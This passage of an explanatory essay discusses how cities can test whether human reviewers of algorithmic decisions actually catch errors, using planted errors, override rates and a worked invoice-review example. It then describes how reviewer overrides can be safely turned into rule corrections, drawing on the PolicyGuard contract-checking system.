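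Green proposes that agencies first justify using an algorithm for the decision and show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review this justification before the agency could adopt the algorithm.

Michigan's MiDAS fits Green's argument, since the agency later reversed 44% of the fraud findings made with some human involvement. Many of the experiments in which people accepted wrong recommendations also fit it.

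One reply is that these failures are evidence against badly designed review, not against review itself. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) agree that poor oversight can create an illusion of control by giving people responsibility without the means to prevent harm. But they judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, and they divide the work into several layers. One person might correct individual outputs, another might look for patterns over weeks and have the system changed, and a compliance officer might enforce the rules.

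This reply is reasonable, but it does not meet Green's main demand, because defining effective oversight does not show that any particular city has achieved it.

A second reply is that people do not have to catch every kind of error, as Ghanem (2026) argues about software security in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*. Different models, fixed rules and mathematical proofs can provide independent checks for the kinds of faults they cover. People are still needed to decide what the system ought to do, to answer for the result and to stop the system when its own checks may have failed. The city could therefore let a rule engine compare 180,000 with 150,000 and leave the director to decide whether an exception is justified.

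Gaube and colleagues also distinguish the task of taking over when a system reaches its limits from that of detecting errors in its output. Green's critique applies mainly to detecting errors, because a reviewer can agree with the software's recommendation to pay an invoice without checking it. If the software instead reports that it cannot find a certificate and makes no recommendation, the reviewer has no answer to approve, but could still sign without reading.

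Public approval of every tool would also be slow, and a small city may have no data on its reviewers until it tries the software. A trial on closed cases would meet much of Green's demand without putting anyone at risk. If the reviewers miss most of the errors in the trial, the city should not cite them as a safeguard when it asks the council to approve the purchase.

### Planted errors, override rates and review time

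The most direct way to measure review is to plant errors. The city takes closed invoices for which it knows the right decision, changes a decisive fact such as the amount or the supplier's bank account, and attaches a wrong recommendation. It mixes these invoices with the ordinary work and blocks any payment on them. Reviewers should know that the city does this, but not which invoices it has changed. Some planted recommendations should be wrong approvals and others wrong refusals, because a reviewer who refuses everything would catch every wrong approval.

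Planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones. Ghanem proposes testing for this by dividing the checker's miss rate on the system's own errors by the checker's miss rate on errors that someone planted independently. If the city's reviewers miss 15% of planted errors but 30% of the software's own errors, the ratio is 2, and the planted errors understate how often reviewers miss real ones. This could happen because the same confusing documents mislead both the software and the reviewer, or because the reviewer read the software's answer first. To estimate the miss rate on real errors, the city needs other people to recheck a random sample of cases without seeing the recommendation or the first reviewer's decision.

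Catching every planted error does not prove that a reviewer never misses one. Lonkar gives a formula for errors in software that works equally well for reviewers. If a reviewer catches all n planted errors, the highest miss rate consistent with that result, at 95% confidence, is

1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If a reviewer catches all 20 planted errors, the 95% upper confidence bound on the reviewer's miss rate is about 14%. Lowering that bound to 1% requires 299 planted errors, all caught. The calculation assumes that the errors are independent, so 20 invoices with the same altered bank account would provide much less evidence.

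The override rate is easy to record, and it is more informative when compared with the known error rate. If 20% of recommendations are wrong but a reviewer overrides only 5%, the reviewer has caught at most a quarter of the errors. The comparison is not enough to confirm that a reviewer is good, because the reviewer may be overriding correct recommendations.

If opening the three documents behind a recommendation takes at least a minute, a ten-second approval shows that the reviewer did not read them. A ten-minute approval is much weaker evidence that the reviewer did, since they may have been doing something else. If the city sets a target for review time, reviewers will probably leave files open until they reach it. It is better to use short times to choose which cases to check.

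### Three reviewers and 1,500 invoices

Lonkar's four outcomes combine these measures: the reviewer catches an error, accepts an error, changes a correct result to a wrong one or passes the case on. Suppose three reviewers each receive 500 of the month's 1,500 escalated invoices. The software recommends paying or refusing each invoice, and 20% of its recommendations are wrong, so each reviewer receives 100 wrong recommendations and 400 right ones.

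| Result for 500 invoices | Reads the files | Always agrees | Overrides 20% at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 75 | 0 | 20 |
| Errors accepted | 15 | 100 | 80 |
| Correct results spoiled | 12 | 0 | 80 |
| Cases passed on | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Correct results confirmed | 378 | 400 | 320 |
| Override rate | 17.4% | 0% | 20% |
| Wrong decisions after review | 27 | 100 | 160 |

The random reviewer's override rate exactly matches the software's error rate, but this reviewer makes the most wrong decisions. Someone who looked only at override rates would choose the wrong person to train the others.

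At $40 a review, each reviewer costs $20,000. If every wrong decision costs $1,000, the reviewer who reads the files catches 75 errors and spoils 12 correct results, which saves $63,000. The reviewer who always agrees saves nothing. The random reviewer adds $60,000 in mistakes, so the city would be better off without that review, even if it still had to pay for it.

In this example, the reviewer passed 20 cases to someone else, and half of them had wrong recommendations, so the reviewer was right to be unsure. But a reviewer who passed on all 500 cases would approve no wrong recommendations and overturn no correct ones, and would only have moved the work to someone else. The city should therefore track how many cases each reviewer passes on and what happens to them.

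In a real month, the city would not know which recommendations were wrong, but it could plant 20 errors among each reviewer's invoices. Reviewing the planted errors at 20 minutes each would take 20 hours across all reviewers and cost $2,400, or 4% of the review budget. If a reviewer caught 15 of the 20, the estimated catch rate would be 75%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 51% to 91%. One month's score is enough to identify someone who catches nothing but too imprecise to rank two competent reviewers, so the city should combine several months before it draws conclusions about individuals.

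Lonkar also recommends measuring how often reviewers agree on the same case. This helps find unclear rules, but two reviewers who accept everything will always agree. The city can learn more by giving each reviewer two versions of a file that differ in one decisive fact. A reviewer who gives the same answer to both has probably missed that fact.

### Using reviewers' decisions to correct the rules

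An override may mean that the software misread a document, that a rule is wrong or that the case deserves an exception. Researchers at Fujitsu designed *PolicyGuard* so that lawyers could correct each kind of fault separately. It turns every guideline in a company's contract policy into a logical formula and a set of yes-or-no questions. For example, one formula flags a confidentiality agreement that covers spoken information without requiring written confirmation. A language model answers whether the agreement covers spoken information and whether it requires written confirmation, and a separate program applies the formula to the answers.

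A June 2026 study tested PolicyGuard on 95 guidelines and five real contracts, or 475 policy-contract pairs. Its verdicts matched those of the company's legal staff on 93.4% of the pairs. Calling every pair compliant would have scored 86.5%, so the gain is smaller than it first appears, but that method would never find a breach. The same language model scored only 75.8% when asked for the whole verdict directly, mainly because it flagged too many compliant clauses. Slightly more than half of PolicyGuard's flags on one contract were false alarms, so the reviewers still had plenty to correct.

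The paper describes three corrections from building and testing the system:

| What the reviewers found | What they changed |
|---|---|
| A question asked whether information had to be marked confidential "at the time of disclosure", which added an unintended condition | The wording of that question |
| The model answered every question correctly, but the formula combined the answers too broadly and raised a false alarm | The formula, which they then tested on several different kinds of clause |
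| The rule worked correctly, but the clause needed no action in that particular contract | Nothing in the rule; they recorded an exception for that contract |

The third correction is the easiest to get wrong. If the reviewers had rewritten the rule to allow the clause, the system might have missed the same clause in a contract where it mattered. Similarly, when the city's director grants an exception for the records system, the software should not learn to accept a $180,000 price without competition.

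PolicyGuard's separate parts make it easier to apply the narrowest correction that fixes the problem. The system also gave the same verdict in all ten repeated runs on 97% of the pairs, so a reviewer can usually tell whether a correction worked. But the three cases are illustrations, and the paper does not report how much reviewers' corrections improved accuracy overall or how often they introduced new errors.

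Those new errors could be serious if the software turns a reviewer's decisions into rules, because it would then repeat a mistake from one case in similar cases. In the invoice example, 12 of the careful reviewer's 87 overrides were wrong, or about one in seven. If the city automatically converted every override into a rule, a similar share of its new rules could be wrong, even with a good reviewer.

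A mistaken rule can also keep lawyers from seeing the cases that would reveal the mistake. Suppose a lawyer wrongly decides that "customer data" excludes backups. Applied to one purchase, the decision affects one supplier, but if it becomes a rule, the software returns "satisfied" whenever another contract with that wording allows foreign backups. None of those contracts reaches a lawyer who might disagree. Escalations and overrides both fall, so the city's statistics appear to improve.

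The city should therefore treat an override as a proposal to change the rule. A second reviewer can decide the same case without seeing the first decision, and the policy owner can then approve or reject the new wording. Before the new wording takes effect, the software should apply it to past cases and list every verdict that changes. PolicyGuard tests each rule on a passage that should trigger it, and the city also needs passages that should not trigger it. If the lawyer expected the new wording to change two past verdicts and it changes 40, it is probably broader than the correction that prompted it.

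Even after these tests, the city should keep the old version and, for the first few months, have a lawyer review a random sample of the cases the new rule settles. Otherwise, the only people likely to discover the mistake are the residents whose data ends up abroad.
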